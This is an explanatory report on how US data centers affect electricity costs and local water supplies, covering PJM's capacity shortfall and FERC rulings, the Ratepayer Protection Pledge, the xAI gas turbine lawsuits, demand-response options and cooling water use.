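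The plan PJM filed on July 31 aimed to make up the July auction's 6,831 MW shortfall. According to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), it would buy only from new resources that could start by June 2032, under commitments of up to 15 years, and pay an average of up to $555 per MW-day. If PJM bought the full amount at that price, it would owe the sellers about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. These resources would also have to join the regular capacity auctions, and what they earn there could offset much of this cost.

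PJM also started matching data centers with power plant developers so they could sign contracts directly. Each megawatt they contracted would reduce the purchase. PJM planned to divide the cost of the remaining purchase among utility areas according to each area's share of the target, and then charge the suppliers in each area. Howland reported that PJM acknowledged the plan depended on states preventing cost shifts to retail customers.

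On September 29, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. It ordered further review of how PJM would divide the cost, what happens when a company leaves PJM, and how much collateral suppliers must post. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). FERC also encouraged PJM to file a better version instead of waiting for the review to finish.

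The Energy Department backed FERC in a rare filing. It wanted large users to pay for the new supply, with the option to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). It also suggested that PJM track whether each project opens, shrinks or is canceled, so that PJM can assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible for them (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026).

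PJM's revised plan, filed on October 29, ties the cost more closely to data centers. Utilities will report how much their firm large loads will grow between the summer of 2026 and the 2028/29 supply year, and each area will pay in proportion to its share of that growth (PJM, 2026). If the purchase costs $100 million a year and large loads grow by 3,000 MW in one area and 1,000 MW in another, suppliers in the first area pay $75 million.

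That still doesn't determine who pays within an area. A supplier that serves a data center and 200,000 homes could spread its share of the $75 million over all of them, unless its state commission or its contract with the data center prevents it. The formula also relies on forecasts, so a utility that reports a project in good faith could leave its area paying for up to 15 years, even if the developer cancels a year later. PJM's change probably gives utilities a stronger reason to leave out doubtful projects, and their lower forecasts have already reduced the likely size of the purchase.

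The revised plan also closes two ways to avoid the cost. A supplier that leaves PJM has to keep paying until the commitments end, and PJM removed an exemption for certain city-owned utilities and cooperatives. Suppliers would have to post less collateral than under the first plan. Howland reported that the consulting firm ICF thinks the changes reduce the risk to utilities. PJM wants to open bidding on March 1, 2027, and publish the results on May 10.

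### What technology companies have promised

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4, 2026. They promised to pay for the power plants and grid equipment their data centers need, so that other customers don't have to.

Some had already made their own promises. In January, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and OpenAI said it would pay its own way on energy. Anthropic, which didn't sign the March pledge, said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and would work with utilities to estimate and cover the data centers' effect on consumers' prices.

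These promises are voluntary. A state commission can't fine a company for breaking a White House pledge, and a household can't use the pledge to dispute a bill. A promise becomes enforceable when the company signs a contract with a utility or accepts a tariff that includes it. Amazon's agreement with PECO, for example, requires payments that PECO can collect and FERC has reviewed. Developers that rent buildings to technology companies may not have signed any pledge, but a tariff applies to them as well.

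There is little public evidence that companies are complying with the pledge. In its October statement, the Energy Department praised the pledge but gave no figures for plants built or money paid. Checking a company's record would require its contracts, many of which are confidential, and a list of the upgrades built for each site, which FERC is still trying to get PJM to publish.

The promises also differ in what they cover. A company can pay its whole bill and the full cost of its grid connection while its demand still raises the price of capacity for everyone else. Only Anthropic's promise clearly covers that effect, and it depends on an estimate of how large the effect is. PJM's market monitor has a method for estimating the combined effect of all data centers, but the result depends on which sites it removes from the forecast first. For a single company, the estimate could range from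 almost nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars.

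## Private power plants and reduced use at peak hours

A data center developer that can't wait years for new power lines can open sooner by generating its own electricity or agreeing to draw less from the grid when supply is short. Either choice can reduce the costs passed on to other customers, but an on-site plant exposes nearby residents to exhaust and noise.

### Building a power plant beside the data center

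Most on-site plants burn natural gas, in turbines that work like jet engines or in piston engines the size of a truck. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction and produce little smog-forming pollution. Batteries run down within hours, so they can't replace a power plant, but they can supply power during a sudden failure and smooth out rapid changes in a training cluster's demand.

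Early in 2026, the research company Cleanview counted 46 US data center projects, with a combined capacity of about 56 GW, whose developers intended to build their own power supply. That was roughly 30% of all planned US data center capacity. Most of these power plants were still only planned, and some will probably never open, for the same reasons that utilities' lists of applicants overstate demand.

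Makers of the largest turbines have sold their production years ahead. Developers in a hurry often buy or rent smaller units, some mounted on trailers, which arrive sooner but use more fuel per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose a campus that uses 1,000 MW at its peak and 800 MW on average builds 1,250 MW of small gas turbines, so it can keep running when some fail. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the high end of the range in New Jersey's investigation, the plant would cost $3.75 billion. Repaying that over 20 years at 8% interest takes about $380 million a year, or 5.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour the campus uses. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu) and the turbines need 9 million Btu per megawatt-hour, fuel adds 3.6 cents. The total is about 9 cents before maintenance, or just over 6 cents if the plant costs half as much to build.

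The total wholesale cost of power in PJM averaged about 11.7 cents per kWh in the first seven months of 2026. A campus with steady demand would pay less than that average, because it spreads charges based on peak demand over more hours. On-site power in PJM may therefore cost about the same as grid power. In Texas, on-site power would usually cost more than grid power, and developers pay the difference mainly to open earlier. The Oregon State model projected a 2030 wholesale price there below 4 cents per kWh, even with every announced data center running.

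Private plants also compete with other customers for gas. If its plant used 9 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour, the campus in the example would burn about 0.17 billion cubic feet a day, roughly what a million gas-heated homes use. If all 56 GW of the projects Cleanview counted ran this way, they would need more than 9 billion cubic feet a day, almost a tenth of US production. This demand would probably raise gas prices for households and grid power plants. But if the same campuses used the grid, gas plants would still supply much of their power, so private plants would cause only part of the increase.

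### Why these sites still want a grid connection

A campus that relies entirely on its own plant has to buy enough spare units to keep running during breakdowns and repairs. In the example, the extra 250 MW costs up to $750 million. A grid connection can replace much of that equipment and lets the owner sell surplus power. In the Oregon State model of Texas, those sales also reduced the added cost to households.

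The grid's owner still has to keep lines ready in case the private plant fails. PJM's rules used to let customers subtract on-site generation from their demand before PJM calculated transmission charges. At $96 per kilowatt a year, the rate in the earlier example, a campus with 1,000 MW of its own generation could avoid $96 million a year and still use the grid as a backup. According to *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie, FERC found these rules unfair for large loads because they allowed cost shifts and weakened reliability. The National Law Review reports that FERC has since accepted a 50 MW threshold for such subtractions, which doesn't count backup generators.

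In December 2025, FERC also told PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service for data centers beside power plants. Customers can reserve a smaller amount of guaranteed service or accept service that PJM may interrupt. A 1,000 MW campus with a 900 MW plant could reserve only 100 MW, so the utility would need to build only enough transmission capacity for 100 MW. If the plant broke down, the campus would have to cut its demand to 100 MW.

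In *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, Foley, also a law firm, expects the new services to help some developers avoid expensive upgrades and long delays. A temporary version would let a site start on interruptible power while the utility finishes the upgrades. The framework includes a rule against switching back and forth between guaranteed and interruptible service, to stop customers from exploiting changes in capacity prices.

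### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The AI company xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus data center in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time. In the spring of 2025, when xAI had no air permit for the turbines, the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 of them from the air.

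That July, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW. The permit limited them to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which requires equipment that removes most of these gases from the exhaust. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog.

Measurements of the earlier pollution gave conflicting results. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data center had risen 79% since it opened. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they lasted only two days and didn't measure ozone, the main component of smog. The satellite data cover a longer period, but they can't easily separate the turbines' emissions from those of nearby industry, and peak readings exaggerate the change in what residents normally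 breathe.

xAI put the power plant for its next data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the complaint accuses xAI and a subsidiary of installing turbines without permits between August and December 2025. By April 2026 there were at least 27 turbines, which together could generate at least 495 MW.

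The complaint estimates that these turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per megawatt of capacity, that is almost ten times the limit in the Memphis permit. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, estimates more than 5,000 tons in its press release *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), along with more than 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde. All of these are estimates of what the plant could emit, not measurements. The two nitrogen oxide figures may cover different numbers of turbines.

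xAI relied on advice from Mississippi's environmental regulator, which told the company in July 2025 that the turbines didn't need permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. In March 2026, the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, but the lawsuit concerns the units that xAI had already installed without permits.

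The Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit on xAI's side in June, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security, according to DiGangi (2026) in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*. The Defense Department also disclosed that the military had used Grok, xAI's AI model, to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. The Justice Department then tried to end the lawsuit, arguing that the government can dismiss a citizen suit, which private parties bring to enforce an environmental law.

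The court rejected that argument on October 19. It allowed the government to take part in the case but found nothing in the Clean Air Act that would let the government end the suit on its own. An appeals court had already refused to pause the proceedings. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

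On October 30, Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI its view, but ruled that the view didn't bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. She also rejected xAI's claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional. The case can proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether to order pollution controls or impose penalties. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost about $45 million.

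The ruling matters to other developers because trailer-mounted turbines appeal to them partly for how quickly they can be installed, and waiting for an air permit removes some of that advantage. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and regulators in other states may still treat such turbines as exempt.

Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise, saying the plant has lowered their home values and quality of life (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of the claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*). The rules that protect ratepayers deal with electricity bills, so they don't address the plant's noise or exhaust.

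### Spare room outside the worst hours

Utilities and grid operators build for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so many plants and lines have unused capacity the rest of the time. Suppose a grid can serve a peak of 150 GW, and existing demand exceeds 145 GW in only 40 hours a year. A group of data centers that draws 5 GW could run at full power in all the remaining hours. If demand in those 40 hours is spread evenly between 145 and 150 GW, the data centers would have to cut their use by an average of 2.5 GW. The cuts would total 0.1 TWh a year, or about 0.2% of the 44 TWh they would otherwise use.

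Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 how much constant new load each of 22 regions could add without raising its seasonal peak. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024, and the regions cover about 95% of US peak demand.

| Share of the new load's annual energy cut | New load the grids could add | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
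| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In nearly nine out of ten of the hours with cuts, the new load could keep at least half its power. For comparison, Smith and colleagues project that the year-round average power demand of US data centers will grow by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030.

These totals are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The Duke study used total demand in each region and did not model the power lines within it, which may be too full to serve a particular site. Plant owners also do much of their maintenance in spring and autumn, which reduces spare capacity. The 76 GW is spread across the country, but data centers tend to be built in clusters. Ordinary growth in demand from homes and factories would also leave less capacity for data centers.

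### What AI operators can turn down

Training is easier to interrupt because the program regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and can restart from it after a pause. A 0.5% cut in annual energy use equals about 44 hours of operation at full power. If the whole cut fell during a single 100-day training run, the model would be finished about two days late. The main drawback is that expensive chips sit idle, and a company racing its competitors may value two days highly.

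Interrupting inference affects users immediately, but an operator can reduce power use by delaying jobs that nobody is waiting for, running chips more slowly, or sending requests to data centers in other regions. Sending requests elsewhere requires idle machines there, and a heat wave or cold spell can strain the grid in several regions at once. An inference site may therefore be able to give up a quarter of its power for a few hours, but not all of it.

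One trial suggests that partial cuts can work. In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI, whose partners included Nvidia, Oracle and EPRI, reduced the power use of a 256-chip cluster in Phoenix by 25% for three hours of high demand while keeping the computing jobs within agreed performance limits. The cluster drew well under 1 MW, and the largest AI sites draw more than a thousand times as much. In August 2025, Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids are under strain.

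A campus as large as 1 GW would have to reduce its demand over several minutes and restore it just as gradually, because dropping all its load in a second would cause the kind of disturbance that PJM had to contain in July 2026.

A data center can also switch to backup generators and keep all its computers running. This reduces demand on the grid by the same amount, but most of these generators burn diesel and emit more nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour than a gas plant with modern controls. Electricity supply is often tight on hot afternoons, when sunlight turns these gases into smog most quickly.

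### Rules in Texas and PJM

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to regulate new customers with demand of at least 75 MW. They must disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, and tell the utility about their backup generation. Sites that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders outages. During an emergency, ERCOT can also require sites with enough backup generation to run on it or reduce their demand, after giving them notice. The law also created a voluntary program that pays large customers to use less electricity.

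In 2025, PJM's market monitor asked FERC to confirm that PJM can refuse transmission service to large loads it can't supply reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, finding that the monitor hadn't shown that PJM would violate any requirement without that authority (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026). PJM then planned to let the data centers connect but cut their power before anyone else's.

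PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) set out the plan in July, and PJM filed it with FERC on August 13. From June 2027, the plan would have applied to new loads that didn't bring enough capacity to cover their own needs. The threshold was 50 MW, according to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). When supplies ran low, PJM would have told utilities to reduce these customers' demand before calling on customers who are paid to cut their use. Forced blackouts were the last step in the emergency sequence.

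The plan would also have kept these loads out of the capacity auctions from 2029/30 until they brought new supply. This addressed the effect of unbuilt data centers on capacity prices, but only for growth beyond the 2028/29 forecast. Data centers already in that forecast would have kept affecting prices. PJM would also have bought no reserves for the excluded loads, so it would probably have had to cut their power more often as their numbers grew.

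PJM left it to the states to decide whether data centers were entitled to payment for reducing their electricity use and which customers would fund it. Without state action, households could have ended up paying data centers to use less electricity during a shortage they helped cause. PJM noted that companies could waive the payments in keeping with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

FERC rejected the curtailment plan on October 9, along with the rules for loads that bring their own capacity. States control retail service, and FERC objected that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed (2026), *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investor newsletter). FERC's concern about discrimination is understandable, because two identical data centers could have been treated differently if one opened before June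 2027 and the other after. PJM argued that existing customers shouldn't lose reliability because of new ones that bring no supply.

Texas avoided the jurisdictional problem because its legislature has power over both retail service and the ERCOT market. In PJM, the decision now rests largely with the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The 13 states and Washington, D.C., could decide differently, and PJM may also file a new version of its plan.

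Gayed argues that contracts for new power plants are a better remedy than curtailment, citing a deal Google signed with the power company Constellation on October 6. Google will buy 890 MW of new output for 20 years from upgrades at 11 nuclear reactors. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. The first upgrade is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032. A separate 15-year contract covers 2,700 MW from existing plants, so it adds nothing to the region's supply.

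The deal shows that a large company will pay for new capacity even when no rule requires it. But data centers open before the new capacity is ready, so in a region already short of power, curtailment may be the only protection for other customers until then.

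## How data centers use water and strain local supplies

A data center can cut its electricity use on a hot afternoon by evaporating water to carry away heat. The water usually comes from the same treatment plants that supply nearby homes. Whether a town can spare it depends on the cooling system, the weather and how much water other customers use that day.

### How the cooling works

Data center cooling has two stages, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centers' demands on public water systems. The first stage moves heat away from the computers. The second releases it outdoors and accounts for nearly all the water loss.

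In the first stage of cooling, fans blow cool air through ordinary servers. AI chips often produce too much heat for that, so many AI sites use direct-to-chip cooling, which pumps liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid circulates in a sealed loop that needs little water after the first fill. Air still cools the other parts of the server, removing about 20% or more of the heat.

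Three kinds of equipment can handle the second stage:

- **Cooling towers** let warm water from the building fall through moving air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and pumps send the cooled water back inside. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain part of the water into the sewer and replace it.
- **Dry coolers** work like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air over pipes of warm liquid, and no water evaporates. They can't cool the liquid below the outdoor temperature, so a site that needs 75°F liquid on a 100°F day must also run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines.
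- **Hybrid systems** use dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporation on the hottest days.

Newer AI equipment can be cooled with warmer liquid. Gaster (2026) reports in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* that Nvidia's Rubin systems accept liquid at up to 113°F. A dry cooler can supply that on a 100°F day without chillers or evaporation. Microsoft has also introduced a design that evaporates no water for cooling. Gaster describes such designs as a bit more expensive than older ones.

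The "closed loop" that developers often promise can be just the first stage of cooling. One technology company is building an Indiana data center with a closed loop that recirculates the same water around its servers. Han and colleagues found that the company has still reserved 8 million gallons of water a day (MGD) because it plans to use evaporative cooling outdoors in the hottest weather.

### How much water evaporation takes

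Evaporating one liter of water at about 30°C absorbs roughly 2.4 megajoules of heat. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so removing 1 kWh of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water.

A site that draws 100 MW all day uses 2.4 million kWh, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing that heat entirely by evaporation would take about 0.95 million gallons (3.6 million liters) of water. Han and colleagues find that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, so the site would need to withdraw about 1.3 million gallons a day. For planning, Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computing needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, and possibly more than 5 million in hot climates.

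The industry's standard measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE):

WUE = liters of water consumed on site / kWh used by the computing equipment

A site that evaporated water for all its cooling, all year, would have a WUE of about 1.5 times its PUE, or 1.8 liters per kWh at a PUE of 1.2. Most operators are far below this. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) modeled a US average of 0.36 for 2023 in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the previous edition of the Berkeley Lab report. Han and colleagues found a range of 0.10 to 1.36 among five of the largest operators, using the companies' reports for 2024.

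*How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) cites an estimate of 1.8 for AI data centers. That matches year-round evaporation at a PUE of 1.2, so it is probably closer to an upper limit than to an average for new AI sites.

WUE figures are hard to compare between companies. Some companies count only the water a site consumes, while others count all the water it withdraws. The standard also doesn't distinguish drinking water from recycled wastewater. Seven of the 20 largest operators don't publish a figure, according to Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon Web Services funded.

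### What saving water costs in electricity

Companies report that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, with the largest savings in summer. If a campus with dry coolers and chillers would draw 1,000 MW on the hottest day, evaporative cooling would reduce that to 750 MW. Removing 750 MW of heat by evaporation takes about 7 million gallons of water a day, which the town would supply to reduce demand on the grid by 250 MW.

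Dry cooling also uses some water indirectly, because it needs more electricity and many power plants evaporate water to cool their steam. According to Gaster, steam plants consume an average of about 0.47 gallons per kWh. If such plants supplied the extra 250 MW all day, they would consume about 2.8 million gallons. Dry cooling would still save about 4 million gallons overall, and power plants rarely use drinking water.

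Evaporative cooling's electricity savings are smaller over a whole year. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled data center had a PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than that of another of its sites, which relies on evaporation. The 25 to 35% figures come from companies, some of which were seeking water for new campuses.

These trade-offs are one reason Han and colleagues want utilities to plan power and water together. A hybrid site could evaporate water when the grid is short of power and switch to dry cooling when the water system is under more strain. This works less well in a long heat wave, when both systems can be near their limits.

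### National totals

Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, and that power plants consumed another 211 billion gallons to supply them with electricity. The direct total equals the household use of about 580,000 Americans, according to EPRI. The 2026 update by Smith and colleagues revises the electricity estimates but has no section on water.

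| Water use | Gallons a year |
|---|---|
| US data centers, direct consumption in 2023 | 17.4 billion |
| US data centers, direct consumption projected for 2030 | 60–110 billion |
| Power plants supplying US data centers, consumption in 2023 | 211 billion |
| Alfalfa farms in Arizona | 423 billion |
| US lawns | 3.2 trillion |
| US crop irrigation, withdrawals | about 38 trillion |

Data centers directly use less than 0.1% as much water as irrigation, based on US Geological Survey shares cited by Han and colleagues. Latitude Media's *Data centers hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* gives the figures for alfalfa and lawns. A study by Arizona State University's Kyl Center for Water Policy estimated that data centers in Arizona use less water than the state's golf courses.

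Golf courses and farms mostly use untreated or recycled water, though. Han and colleagues estimate that drinking water makes up about 10% or less of the water golf courses apply. Data centers depend far more on treated water. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* reports that city systems supply 97% of it. Comparing total volumes therefore gives little idea of the load on a town's treatment plant.

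Han and colleagues' projection for 2030 assumes that data centers will use as much water per kWh as they did in 2024. If the industry cut water use per kWh by 10% every year, the total would be about half as large. Sites that adopt Nvidia's warmer cooling could reduce the total further, but existing data centers would keep their older equipment for years.

The 211 billion gallon figure is the least certain in the table. Shehabi and colleagues include water that evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs, which serve many purposes besides power. Gaster estimates that power generation consumes 2.1 gallons per kWh in the Pacific Northwest, which has many dams, and 0.13 gallons in solar-heavy California. If steam plants consuming 0.47 gallons per kWh had supplied all of the estimated 176 TWh that data centers used in 2023, the total would have been about 83 billion gallons.

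### The claim about seven states

According to a September 2026 headline, data centers in seven states were using more water than all of California's cities. The article, *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026), put the amount at 10.4 million acre-feet, or about 3.4 trillion gallons. That is about 15 times the direct and indirect water consumption that Shehabi and colleagues estimated for data centers nationwide.

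The number comes from *Water Behind the Watts*, an August 2026 report by Ceres, a nonprofit that promotes sustainable investment. Ceres estimated the fresh water that power plants use to supply data centers in Arizona, California, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, Texas and Virginia. A Bloomberg Law article, summarized by the Water Education Foundation, converted the estimate to acre-feet and compared it with the 8 million acre-feet that California's cities use in an average year.

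Most of the gap comes from the difference between withdrawal and consumption. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes the Ceres figures as withdrawals. Many older power plants draw large volumes of water from a river or lake, use it once for cooling and return almost all of it, warmer. If the seven states use about half of the electricity that US data centers consume, the Ceres total implies about 35 gallons per kWh, more than 70 times what an average steam plant evaporates. California had the highest total, almost 1.4 trillion gallons, because it relied most on hydropower.

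Amir's article was therefore wrong to describe data centers as "consuming" 10.4 million acre-feet. The estimate is also rough, because only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants reported their water use and Ceres applied standard rates to the rest. Kirsten James, who directs Ceres' water program, told Latitude Media that the analysis was at least "directionally" informative.

Withdrawals can still matter in a drought, because a power plant needs enough cool water to keep running. In 2007, Duke Energy had to reduce output at two North Carolina coal plants when the water they returned exceeded the temperature limits in their permits. Ceres found that about two-thirds of the plants it studied were in areas of medium-high to extremely high water stress.

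### Why the hottest day matters most

A water utility sizes its pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, with a margin for fires and droughts. A customer's peaking factor is its highest daily use divided by its average daily use. Han and colleagues put this factor at 1.5 to 2.5 for most groups of customers and typically 3 to 10 for data centers.

A data center that uses 36.5 million gallons of water a year, about as much as 1,200 people use at home, averages 100,000 gallons a day. If its peak daily use is eight times its average, it needs 800,000 gallons on the hottest day. In the latest national survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 840,000 gallons a day available. This one data center could use almost all of that capacity when residents are also using more water.

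Peaking factors tend to be highest at sites that evaporate water only in hot weather. These sites look efficient in annual reports because their total use is low. A Wisconsin data center that *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) identifies as Microsoft's has a requested peak supply of 700,000 gallons a day and an expected average of about 23,000, so its peaking factor is about 30. It needs water for cooling for at most 480 hours a year, but the utility has to keep the capacity available all year.

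Records from West Des Moines, Iowa, show the same pattern at an operating data center. The site used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average month. Han and colleagues calculate from this that its use on the peak day was at least 6.45 times its daily average. The data center used little water in cool months but was still the water utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025. In 2022, the utility said it would consider new data centers only if they could significantly reduce their peak use.

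Storage tanks can help for a few hours, but a heat wave can last for weeks. Data center developers also request more water than they expect to need, in case the weather is extreme or they expand, so some of the capacity a utility reserves for them may never be used. Developers request excess power capacity from electric utilities in much the same way.

### What the new capacity could cost

Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, Han and two other researchers estimated how much water capacity data centers will need nationwide by multiplying projected average daily withdrawals by a peaking factor of 4.5. In their low-growth case, average withdrawals rise from 68 million gallons per day (MGD) in 2024 to 223 MGD in 2030, which raises peak capacity by 697 MGD, from 306 to 1,003 MGD. In the high-growth case, peak capacity rises by 1,451 MGD. New York City uses about 1,000 MGD on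 an average day.

New water capacity for data centers would cost an estimated $7 billion to $58 billion. This assumes $10 million to $40 million per million gallons per day (MGD) of capacity, a range based on a review of 17 water projects. If water use per kWh fell by 10% a year, data centers would need only 227 to 604 MGD of new capacity, costing $2 billion to $24 billion.

These results depend heavily on the peaking factor. One estimate put the factor at 3.5 to 3.7 for Northern Virginia, which has many data centers with different cooling systems. At 3.6, the national estimates would be 20% lower, but some new sites plan for factors of 6 to 8. Smith and colleagues' newer forecast implies that data centers' electricity use will grow about 22% a year through 2030, in the upper half of the 13 to 27% range that Han and colleagues used.

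The totals also add together peaks that occur on different days in different places, and some towns already have spare capacity. They are best read as the combined size of many local projects. Even $58 billion would be small compared with what technology companies are spending on data centers, but a small water system could struggle to pay its share.

### Who pays for the pipes

Many state laws require large new customers to help pay for the water projects they make necessary. Han and colleagues collected several examples of who has paid for such projects.

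| Place | Peak water supply | Cost of upgrades | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leesburg, Virginia | 0.64 MGD | $25 million | The technology company |
| A small town in Wisconsin | 1.2 MGD | More than $100 million | The developer |
| A planned campus in Virginia | 2 MGD, rising to 8 | About $300 million | The operator, according to the current plan |
| An industrial district in Indiana | 8 MGD of 25 MGD added | More than $1 billion for the district | Partly the state |
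| Newton County, Georgia | 6 MGD requested | Not published | Customers, unless the county finds other funding |

Leesburg had enough water overall, but parts of its network could not carry the additional water. The upgrades cost about $39 million per MGD, near the top of the range in the national estimate. The Wisconsin upgrades cost more than $80 million per MGD, so the national range may be too low for small towns. In Louisiana, a technology company has promised up to $400 million for public water projects to support its campus.

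Newton County, east of Atlanta, shows what can happen without such a promise. In 2025, a proposed data center asked for about 6 MGD, which could have used up the county's spare supply. The existing system could not have met the request, and a representative of the water authority responded, "we just don't have the water". The county expects upgrades for industrial customers and other growth, not just data centers, to raise water rates by 33% over two years, compared with a usual increase of about 2% a year.

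Money can't remove every obstacle to expanding a water supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, where Google has operated data centers since 2006, the city wants to enlarge a reservoir on federal land. The expansion requires a federal environmental review and approval, so the city has considered asking Congress to transfer the land. In Virginia, expanding the planned campus's supply to 8 MGD would limit the water available for other development, according to county records. The regional authority would need to find a new source decades earlier than planned, and developing one can take 20 years or more.

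Han and colleagues therefore recommend that companies become "water capacity neutral", which means adding as much peak capacity to a local system as they use. Several technology companies already promise to be "water positive" by returning more water to the environment than they consume, but restoring a wetland in one place doesn't help a treatment plant elsewhere meet peak demand on a hot afternoon.

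### What companies and cities keep secret

Google's water use in The Dalles, Oregon, was secret for years. When The Oregonian newspaper asked for the records in 2021, the city sued to keep them confidential as a trade secret. The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. Google had also agreed to pay about $28.5 million for new water facilities, and residents had to judge that agreement before they could see how much water the company used.

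Other utilities treat a data center's allocation as confidential business information. Most companies publish only annual totals, which hide peak use, and they often combine all their sites, which hides where the water is used. In the Wisconsin town that needed more than $100 million of upgrades, early reports said the 1.2 MGD request was for cooling, but the developer later said it was for fighting fires.

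Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute, a water research organization, found usable figures for 65 large data centers worldwide. Average withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day, with a median of 121,000. The companies' reports didn't state how large the sites were or whether a figure covered one building or a whole campus, and few described the cooling system. Without those details, residents can't use the results to predict how much water a proposed site would need.

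The federal government has some figures on data centers' water use and local governments have others, but nobody has combined them, according to Trygve M. (2026), writing in *Analyst Notes* for the data organization USAFacts. California's disclosure rules are weak even as developers move into water-stressed communities, according to Becker (2026) in *Data centers are guzzling California’s water. We have no idea how much*.

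Companies disclose even less about the water that power plants use on their behalf. Among the four largest operators, only Meta publishes a figure, and in 2024 it was more than 20 times what its data centers consumed directly. Amazon told Latitude Media that it tracks this water but is waiting for an industry standard before publishing its figure.

### Whether the worry is exaggerated

Gaster, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that the problem is manageable. Data centers and the power plants that supply them account for less than 1% of US water consumption, and the country as a whole has no shortage. Designs that use almost no water are already available. Gaster also thinks some opponents focus on water because water rules let them delay projects they dislike for other reasons.

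Industry groups also say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study for Virginia's legislature. Cooley and Shimabuku tested that claim against their 65 sites. About 91% withdrew more than the average large office building, which uses 18,000 gallons a day, and the median site withdrew 6.7 times as much. But their sites are mostly run by major technology companies, and the office figures date from 2012. Many data centers in Northern Virginia use dry cooling, so the state study's finding could be accurate for Virginia but not for other places.

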